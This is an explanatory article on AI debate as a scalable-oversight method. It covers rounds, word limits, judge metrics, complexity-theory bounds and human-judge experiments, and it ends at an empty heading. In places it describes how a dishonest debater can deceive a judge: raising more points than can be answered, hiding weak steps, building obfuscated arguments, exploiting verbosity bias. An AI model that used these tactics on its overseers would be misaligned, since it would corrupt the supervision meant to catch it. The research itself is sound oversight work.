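# Rounds, word limits and transcript length in AI debate experiments

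## What are rounds, word limits and transcript length in an AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is hard to check. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who decides which is right. The judge is a person or a smaller AI model that knows less than the debaters or is worse at the task. Researchers consider debate a technique for scalable oversight, which is research on how to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

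A *round* of an AI debate is one exchange in which each debater speaks once, either simultaneously or in turn. A *speech* is what one debater says in a round, and the *word limit* is the most words a speech may contain. *Transcript length* is the total number of words the judge has to read, which is roughly rounds × debaters × words per speech. These settings determine how much evidence the judge sees and whether either debater can answer the other.

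### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two agents, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Both of these statements are *rebuttals*, speeches that answer the opponent's earlier one. If the debate had stopped after one round, the judge would not have heard about the passport.

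The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that lies is easy to beat, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be true in one setting and false in another. Debate length matters to the claim because the opponent needs a turn, and enough words, to refute a lie.

Debate is meant mainly as a way of training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored and the model is adjusted to produce more of what scored well. When people supply the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If those people cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the model learns to sound right. Debate instead bases the score on the verdict of a judge who has heard both sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking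 in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) polled an AI judge eight times on each debate about a mathematics problem. If six of the eight votes went to the model that wrote the solution, that model received 0.75 and the model criticising it received 0.25.

After training, the agent can answer questions directly, without a debate. The judging therefore happens during training, which takes a great many debates. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, and suggested training a separate model to predict the human verdicts. Most experiments since then have involved no training. They have existing models or people debate, and use the judge's accuracy to estimate how good a training signal debate would be.

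### Hidden passages and critics

A debate experiment needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and an answer key to check the judge's decisions. The *hidden-passage debate* provides both. The debaters can read a text, and the judge sees only the parts they quote. Most of these experiments use science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. One debater is given the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are invented, background knowledge hardly helps the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct before the debate began, and in 91% of debates their estimates were between 45% and 55%.

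A debater could make up a quotation. To prevent the judge from relying on invented quotations, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a tool that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Hiding the text gives the judge less information without making it less able, so some of what a debate achieves in this design is just delivering evidence. For that reason, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also included debates on mathematics, coding and logic questions with no article, where the judge was a weaker model that saw everything the debaters saw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,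 2026) also hid no passage. In that study, 507 people and a range of AI models judged claims about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most non-specialists, such as mirror life.

In all these designs the experimenter assigns two rival answers. Often, though, there is only one answer to judge. In *proposer-critic debate*, one AI offers an answer, another assesses or attacks it, and the judge labels the answer right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version on programming and logic problems in which the critic states whether it agrees with the proposer, and the two then argue for two rounds. Neither has to defend a position it would not take itself, and both can win or both can lose. By contrast, in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward is 1 − r, where r is the proposer's reward,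 so the critic gains whenever the judge turns against the answer, even if the answer is correct.

Rounds are awkward to count in this format, because a solution, a critique and a reply by the proposer make three speeches, or one and a half rounds. Listing the speeches is clearer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, described its protocols this way for a 2026 comparison of a proposal alone, a proposal with a critique, and a proposal with a critique and a rebuttal.

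### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

Michael and colleagues devised *consultancy* as a baseline for testing whether a second debater helps. A single AI or person, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which an adviser knows the truth and may be arguing against it.

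That makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because a model gives poor advice when it has to argue for an answer it would reject. In *open consultancy* the consultant picks its own answer. Elasky and colleagues use that version as their main comparison, so that the only difference from debate is that the consultant has no critic.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a setup called double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for different answers and the judge reads both sets of speeches together. The judge sees the case for each side, as in a debate, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. Any gap between double consultancy and debate therefore measures what the debaters gain by answering each other, which is the usual reason for holding a second round.

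### Judge accuracy and honest win rate

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the correct answer, or correctly labels a single answer as right or wrong. *Honest win rate* is how often the debater defending the correct answer wins. In a two-answer debate, these rates are equal because exactly one debater defends the correct answer and the judge must choose one debater.

A model's win rate measures how persuasive it is. Khan and colleagues define it as the share of questions on which the judge picks that model's answer, averaged over two runs in which the debaters swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. When a model debates a copy of itself, its win rate is always 50%, however accurate the judge is. Khan and colleagues, like Arnesen and colleagues, therefore take win rates from matches between different models and accuracy from matches between identical ones.

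When a critic assesses a single answer, honest win rate and judge accuracy can differ. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge who accepts every answer gives the honest proposer a win rate of 100% but is accurate 70% of the time. Another judge wrongly rejects 10 of the 70 correct answers and rightly rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. With this judge, the honest proposer wins 60 times out of 70, or 86%, but accuracy rises to 80%. If the critic is free to agree with the proposer, both debaters may back the same wrong answer, and then there is no honest debater to win or lose.

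The first of those judges also shows how plain accuracy can mislead, because accepting every answer scores 70% without any judging. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead. F1 is a score for one label, such as "correct". It combines the share of answers given that label that deserve it with the share of deserving answers that received it. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the two labels' F1 scores. The judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of 0.41, and the more discerning judge gets 0.76.

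The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Write TP for correct answers the judge accepts, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and FN for correct answers rejected. The coefficient is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For the discerning judge, this comes to (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100, or about 0.52. For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is treated as 0 by convention.

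Training studies also measure *proposer accuracy*, how often the proposer's own answer is correct, regardless of what the judge decides. Arcadia Alignment prioritizes this over judge accuracy because it sees the purpose of training as producing a model that answers well.

### The arithmetic of length

Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates with a limit of 150 words per speech. With two debaters, a transcript is at most 900 words, which takes four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 225 words a minute, not counting time to think.

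A consultant speaks once in a round where a pair of debaters speaks twice, so its speeches must be twice as long to fill the same transcript. Khan and colleagues set the limit at 300 words a speech for consultants and 150 for debaters, and Michael and colleagues likewise doubled the consultant's allowance from 750 characters a speech to 1,500. The judge then reads the same amount in both settings, but under Khan and colleagues' limits a consultant has 900 words in total for its side and a debater has 450. A consultant defending a wrong answer therefore gets twice the space a debater would have, and no opponent.

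The same 900 words can be divided differently. One round of 450-word speeches lets each debater develop an argument in detail, but if both speak at once, neither can answer the other. Nine rounds of 50-word speeches give each debater eight chances to answer, but only two or three sentences per speech. In general, a simultaneous debate of n rounds allows each side n − 1 rebuttals. If the debaters speak in sequence, the second speaker gets one more rebuttal and also has the last word.

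If the word limit stays fixed, extra rounds lengthen the transcript. With two debaters, five rounds at 150 words a speech make 1,500 words, which take nearly seven minutes to read. Moving from one round to three at a fixed limit adds two rebuttals a side and triples the reading, so a change in the judge's accuracy could come from either.

Debate length isn't always measured in words. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which had to name the digit from four or six pixels. In proposer-critic debate, a word limit may cover only part of the transcript. Kenton and colleagues, in 2026, capped the critique and the rebuttal but not the solution, so under a 100-word limit the critique and the rebuttal each add at most 100 words to what the judge reads.

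### What a longer debate buys and costs

A longer debate allows fuller argument. A subtle mistake in a proof may take a paragraph to explain, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their length caps can stop a critic from explaining one properly. More rounds also let debaters respond to what their opponents said. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one independently written argument for each answer, and suspected afterwards that debate might need the counter-arguments they had left out. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments.

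Each extra round takes more of the judge's time. In a pilot for the follow-up, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on their first judgement and another 56 seconds after the second round arrived. Michael and colleagues took 0.05 points off a judge's score for each additional round the judge requested, partly because each round of a hidden-passage debate reveals more of the story, at most 500 characters of quotation out of an average 27,700, or 1.8%. After about 56 rounds of fresh quotations, the judge could have read the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate can make up for what a judge does not know.

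Longer debates also help a dishonest debater, because it can raise more points than its opponent has words to answer or hide a weak step in a long speech. AI judges also show verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer argument whatever its quality. Khan and colleagues imposed their limits partly to contain this bias.

### The settings used from 2018 to 2026

The main studies handle this trade-off quite differently. In the table, word counts marked "about" are converted from characters at six characters per word, including spaces. A dash means the study's methods section gives no word limit.

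| Study | Format | Rounds | Words per speech | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Image hidden from judge | 4 or 6 pixels in all | None; one pixel a turn | AI image classifier |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, single-turn | Two answers; judge has 90 seconds with the passage | 1 | About 85, plus one to three quotations of up to about 40 each | People |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two-turn | Two answers; judge has up to 5 minutes with the passage | 2 | First round as in the single-turn study | People |
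| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden passage | Judge decides when to stop | About 125, of which up to about 40 quoted | People |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden passage | 3 | 150 | People and AI models |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Two answers, with and without a hidden article | 3 | — | AI models |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden passage | 2 | — | AI model trained to judge |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Proposer-critic | Proposal alone, with critique, or with critique and rebuttal | — | AI models |
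| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Proposer-critic | Answer, then 2 | — | AI models |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Proposer-critic | Solution, critique, optional rebuttal | 50, 100 or 150 for critique and rebuttal; solution uncapped | AI model |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Two answers, no hidden passage | 3 | 100 | People and AI models |

Debates with the same number of rounds can differ a good deal in length. Carro and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both ran three rounds, but the transcripts were 600 words long in the first study and 900 in the second. When a study's word limit isn't given, the number of rounds is a poor guide to how much the judge had to read.

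The studies with human judges also cover a narrow range of lengths. Parrish and colleagues ran single-turn debates that gave the judge at most about 420 words of argument and quotation. Michael and colleagues ran sessions that averaged about 1,000 words, including the judge's remarks. At 225 words a minute, these take about two to four and a half minutes to read, so they offer very little direct evidence about how people judge a debate that takes half an hour to read.

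## How many rounds does debate need in theory?

None of the studies in the table above fixed a debate at more than three rounds. Theorists assume a judge of limited ability and two debaters who argue perfectly, then work out which questions the judge can settle as the debate gets longer.

### What each extra statement adds

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is practical to compute. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power.

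With no debate, the judge can settle only the questions it can work out alone, a class that theorists call P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, building a school timetable with no clashes may take a very long time, but checking a finished one is quick. If Bob may then reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has an answer that survives every possible objection. In the holiday example, Alice wins with a destination only if Bob can't name one that the judge prefers.

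Each further statement moves the debate one level up the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes. Theorists widely believe that every level contains questions that the levels below do not. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves.

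| Statements | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| 1 | Is there an x that the judge accepts? | NP |
| 2 | Is there an x that the judge accepts whatever y the opponent replies? | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | The same, with n alternating choices | ΣₙP |
| Grows polynomially with the question | The same, with no fixed number of choices | PSPACE |

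A three-round debate in which the debaters take turns has six statements and corresponds to Σ₆P.

Such a short exchange can settle a large question because a full case for an answer branches into many points and counterpoints, but the debaters need to argue only about the branch where they disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a million, so Alice must say how many of the primes lie below 500,000. If Alice gives the true figure, 41,538, her claim implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and the range halves with every exchange. After 20 exchanges a single number remains, and the judge tests it. Ten more exchanges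 would be enough for a range a thousand times as large.

Halving also sets a minimum length for the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that even a dispute about the average of a large data set has to be narrowed in the same way, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the data set's size.

### Length written and length read

Debaters can avoid those rounds if the judge doesn't have to read everything they write. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives two ways to check a calculation of T steps. In the first, the debaters halve the calculation about log₂ T times. In the second, Alice writes out all T steps at once, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The second method is a form of *cross-examination*, in which the judge may read selected parts of the transcript and the debaters may question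 separate copies of each other.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how much the judge reads. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting both the input and the transcript, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The transcript can be any length.

Their main theorem is that, for every question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect at most a constant times log₂ n bits, where n is the length of the input. The converse also holds, so the questions that need only this much inspection are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the judge may use a fixed set of notes for each input length.

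The proof begins with an ordinary debate whose judge reads the whole transcript and calculates a verdict. In the new debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. If the calculation has m steps, Bob needs log₂ m bits to identify one. The judge reads those bits and checks that step.

For example, suppose the question is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit can answer it with *gates* that each take two bits and output 1 if they differ. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair gives 1, the second pair gives 0, and a final gate combines these into 1, so the number of ones is odd. If Alice claims it is even, she must give the final output as 0, so at least one gate must have the wrong output. Bob names that gate. The judge reads two bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for its output and its two inputs.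 That makes five bits, one more than reading the whole string.

The saving appears with longer inputs. A string of 1,048,576 bits needs 1,048,575 gates. Bob can name any gate with 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. The debaters could also settle this question by repeatedly halving the string. In each round, Alice states whether one half has an odd number of ones, and Bob says which half is wrong.

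| Method | Rounds | Bits the debaters write | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the string | 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Halving | 20 | 40 | 41, including one from the string |
| Cross-examination | 1 | 1,048,595 | 23 |

Cross-examination takes a single round and has by far the longest transcript, but its judge reads the least. The number of rounds therefore doesn't determine how much of the judge's time a debate will take.

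No debate could reduce the 23 bits the judge reads by much. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each place in light of what came before, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, every input bit must be among those places, because otherwise flipping an unseen bit would change the right answer but not the verdict. The judge must therefore read at least log₂ n bits, or 20 here. Letting the judge pick places at random hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17.

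Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 inspections are enough for a million bits, however complex the question, which is right for simple questions like the one above but too low in general. Their bound is log₂ of the circuit's size, plus 3. If checking the debate takes n² gates, about a trillion for this input, the bound is 43, and with n³ gates it is 63, which is still tiny compared with the input. It would be hard to prove that any particular easy question needs many more than log₂ n inspections. A proof that one needs log₂ n + 6 would show that its circuits have at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound of this kind that the researchers knew of was about 5n.

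Experiments with people and language models have not tested any of this, because their judges receive the whole transcript. The 2026 paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real models would need so little reading.

### When debaters can only reveal evidence

In the constructions above, Alice makes claims about large parts of the problem and loses if one of them turns out to be false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied debaters who can't make such claims. In their *feature debate*, each statement reveals one true fact, and after N rounds the judge forms the best estimate those facts allow.

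If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. If it depends on even one more fact, the verdict can be completely wrong. For example, deciding whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones would take a million rounds if each round revealed one bit, and a judge missing a single bit would still give each answer a 50% chance. If debaters can instead make claims about blocks of bits, starting with half a million, and halve the disputed block each round, they need only 20 rounds. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success.

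A dishonest debater can also use up rounds. In one of their examples, the dishonest debater reveals a fact that seems to disprove the true answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing a second fact that shows it doesn't. Some objections take several turns to answer, and if the judge loses patience before then, the judge is left with a false impression.

Debate needs fewer rounds when some facts matter much more than others. Kovařík and Carey considered a case in which each successive fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one more binary digit of a fact. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is roughly the most the answer can vary. This is L/32 after 25 rounds and L/1,024 after 100. They also suggest testing any debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this makes a large difference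 to who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

The handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues was the first test of a budget of this kind. They trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, then set an honest debater against a liar. The debaters needed no training. Before each move, they approximated perfect play by searching 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

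| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer raised the honest debater's win rate by 25 points in the four-pixel debate. Going from four pixels to six, with commitment, raised it by only about 4 points. Commitment also reduced the effect of speaking order. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7%.

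The comparison with random pixels favors debate, however, because a single agent might also choose better pixels than random ones. A 2026 follow-up compared debate with consultancy. In both, the judge saw four of each image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent chose an answer and all four cells. In debate, a proposer chose an answer and two cells, and an opponent chose the other two.

With a judge trained only on random cells, debate did better than a single consultant on all six sets of images. On handwritten digits, the proposer's answer was correct 95.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the consultant. The largest gap was 23 points, on pictures of clothing altered to make them harder to classify. But the experimenters also averaged the judge's guesses over all 58,905 possible choices of four cells, with no agent involved, and this method was correct on 93.5% of the digits. Debate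 never beat that average by more than 1.8 points when the agents played at full strength. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the proposer from finding the rare sets of cells that fooled the judge.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared once the experimenters trained the judge on debates and let it see the proposer's answer. On the digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and one-round debates 93.4% to 94.1%. Splitting the same four cells over two rounds lowered debate's result to between 88.3% and 88.9%. The experimenters had no clear explanation for the drop, but one possible cause is that the agents considered only six options per move in the two-round debates, compared with 36 in the one-round debates. In the tests with the untrained judge, where the agents searched every option, the results for one and two rounds were within half a point of each other.

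### Why the theorems don't fix a number of rounds

The 2018 result assumes that Bob always finds the false half of Alice's claim. A debater with unlimited computing power could do this, but real models have limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that honest debaters can succeed with a polynomial amount of work if a person with enough time could check the whole argument. Outside that case, a dishonest debater may produce an obfuscated argument, whose error nobody can find with reasonable effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents one attempt to prevent this, called *prover-estimator debate*.

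*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much harder extra depth makes a debate for Bob when he can't tell which claim is false. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it, and that a simple majority would be enough. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, Alice must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she says support it, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of hitting a false claim. If Alice instead claimed that 50 of 99 papers were in favour, one error could overturn the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the paper's rules, Alice loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

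The debaters repeat the process on the paper Bob picked. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false claim at each level, his chance of reaching a false claim after d levels is at least ρ^−d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied, but it takes about 4,700 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing one. Each additional level multiplies the number of runs by four. Checking every claim would take far more work, since splitting each claim into 99 over five levels produces about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. An extra round of halving doubles the size of the problem that all-powerful debaters can handle, but with limited debaters, going a level deeper can make a lie several times harder to catch.

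The theorems also assume that the judge gets the last step right. Suppose the judge in this example makes a mistake 1% of the time. Over 4,700 runs, an honest Alice would lose about 47 and a lying Alice about 52, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the results. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed for human answers that vary at random by having many people judge the disputed step. The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the calculation, provided that small shifts in those answers have only a small effect on the result. But the constants in the proof are so large that even a favourable case takes about 20 million judgements for one debate. The researchers left open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

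Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". A debate about where to go on holiday has no input length n from which to calculate a number of rounds, and its debaters may never reach a step as clear-cut as testing whether a number is prime. People also lose track of long debates. They imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is still good enough, just as a beginner can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end, but Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

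For debates in ordinary language, they suggest measuring the length needed instead, by asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If the last few statements still change which side the judge favors, the debate has not settled the question.

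## Do more rounds make human judges more accurate?

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate after a second round of debate than after the first. They asked the judges for a verdict partway through a debate, much as Irving and colleagues suggest. Most later experiments have found that debates of about three rounds help people pick the right answer. But none of them compared shorter debates with longer ones, so nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from the extra rounds.

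### One round, then two

In the single-turn study, 14 freelance writers read science-fiction stories and argued for one answer to each question, right or wrong, without seeing the argument for the other side. Parrish and colleagues then recruited 194 judges through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. Each judge worked under three conditions in turn: the story alone, the story with quotations the writers had picked, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

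Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations added, and 68% to 72% with both quotations and arguments. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this, since half the judges who saw the arguments answered within 57 seconds, and pilot judges did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120. Mistrust may have played a part, as 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments, some after feeling misled. Parrish and colleagues chose to test a different explanation, that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other.

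For the follow-up, Parrish and colleagues hired people to write counter-arguments to the existing arguments. In a sample they checked, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong ones clearly responded to the other side. The 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group of 32. They gave one verdict after the first round and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. In a comparison condition, they saw the quotations without the written arguments.

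Judges could also abstain. The first pay scheme made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure, and a stricter one raised that threshold to 75%. The last two columns of the table exclude abstentions.

| Pay scheme | What judges saw | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 2 | Correct among answers given, round 1 | Correct among answers given, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations only | 74.8% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
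| Abstain below 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations only | 63.3% | 66.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% | 82.0% | 82.9% |

Under the stricter scheme, the share of questions answered correctly rose after the second round by 4.1 points for judges who read the arguments and 3.4 points for judges who read none. Both groups gained because they abstained less often. Their accuracy on the questions they answered changed by less than a point in every row. A statistical test found no effect of the arguments, the second round or the pay scheme.

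This is the most direct evidence on what a second round does for human judges, and it suggests roughly no effect. However, the experiment left rebuttals little room to help, because the judges had the story in front of them and were already right on about four in five of the answers they gave. The first-round writers had also written for a debate with no reply, and never got to answer the attacks on their arguments. Parrish and colleagues partly attributed the result to the questions, some of which asked about matters such as a story's mood, where both answers could be partly right and one was only better than the other. They thought debate might still help on highly technical tasks.

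### When the judge decides when to stop

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the judge decide how long the debate lasted. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters wrote their opening speeches simultaneously and then spoke in turn. After each round, the judge could ask questions, had to state a probability for each answer, and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue.

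The penalty is part of the judge's score:

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. With no extra rounds, a judge who is certain of the correct answer scores 0, and one who is evenly split scores −1. Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by average score but paid them by the hour regardless of score.

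Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 70% likely to be right. Stopping now gives an expected score of 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3, or −0.88. Suppose the judge also expects one more round to leave them 90% sure of A three times out of four, and 90% sure of B the rest of the time. Their expected score would then be 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.47. Subtracting 0.05 for the extra round gives −0.52, which is still better than −0.88, so going on is worthwhile.

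Now suppose the round happens and the judge is 90% sure of A. They expect the next round to raise their confidence to 92% four times out of five and lower it to 82% otherwise. Ignoring the penalty already incurred, the expected score is −0.47 if the judge stops and −0.51 if they continue (−0.46 before the new round's penalty), so they should stop.

Under this scoring rule, an extra round raises a judge's score if it adds more than 0.05 *bits* of information, where one bit takes a judge from an even split to certainty. Debates between people added an average of 0.09 bits per round. Consultancies added 0.01, whether the consultant was a person or GPT-4, and debates between two copies of GPT-4 added almost none. Only debates between people had an average score above the −1 that a judge would get by declaring an even split at the start and ending the session.

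| Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues describe the debates as 68% of the length of the consultancies, but that is the ratio of rounds. Debaters used more of their allowance. Two debaters together wrote about 1,300 characters a round, against 1,000 for a consultant. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters of argument for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so judges read nearly as much in a debate.

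The format with the fewest rounds had the highest accuracy. Judges kept going when they were unsure, so long sessions often involved a hard question or an unhelpful adviser. Because judges chose when to stop, these results don't show whether shorter debates are better or how an extra round would have affected accuracy.

The judges' mistakes give a better hint. Michael and colleagues read every human debate in which the judge chose wrongly, about 24 of them. In a quarter of these, the judge had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed their mind and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. They suggested requiring one more round in both situations. They hadn't expected the problem, because they had set the penalty for each extra round low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would benefit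 from another round if it raised their confidence by two points. They suspected that judges were also avoiding the time and effort of reading another round, which the formula left out.

Those early endings amount to about eight debates. The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how many judges stopped after one round and were right. If most of them were, a compulsory second round would add a lot of reading to correct a few verdicts.

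Debaters weren't good at choosing the length either. In a pilot, debates ran without input from the judge until both sides agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who didn't.

### Three fixed rounds

Khan and colleagues wanted to avoid early stopping, so they fixed the length at three rounds. They considered this the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater can criticise the opponent in round two and defend itself in round three. It also let the judge comment twice.

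The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy picked the most persuasive one. In *static* debates, the judge read a finished transcript. In *interactive* debates, the judge could ask questions or point out problems after a round, and both debaters saw these comments.

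Khan and colleagues found that judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048).

Judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. It also weakens one explanation for why Michael and colleagues got a positive result and Parrish and colleagues did not, which is that Michael's judges could ask questions. Static debates are also cheaper to run, since judges don't have to wait for the speeches and any number of people can judge the same transcript.

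Khan and colleagues found that pooling up to six human judgements of the same question, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six people reading 900 words each take about 24 minutes in total. It is unknown whether one judge spending that time on a longer debate would improve accuracy as much, because the researchers varied the number of rounds only with AI judges. In a survey during the trials, 44% of the 16 human judges who replied said more than three rounds would be useful.

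### Debates about claims the judge already has views on

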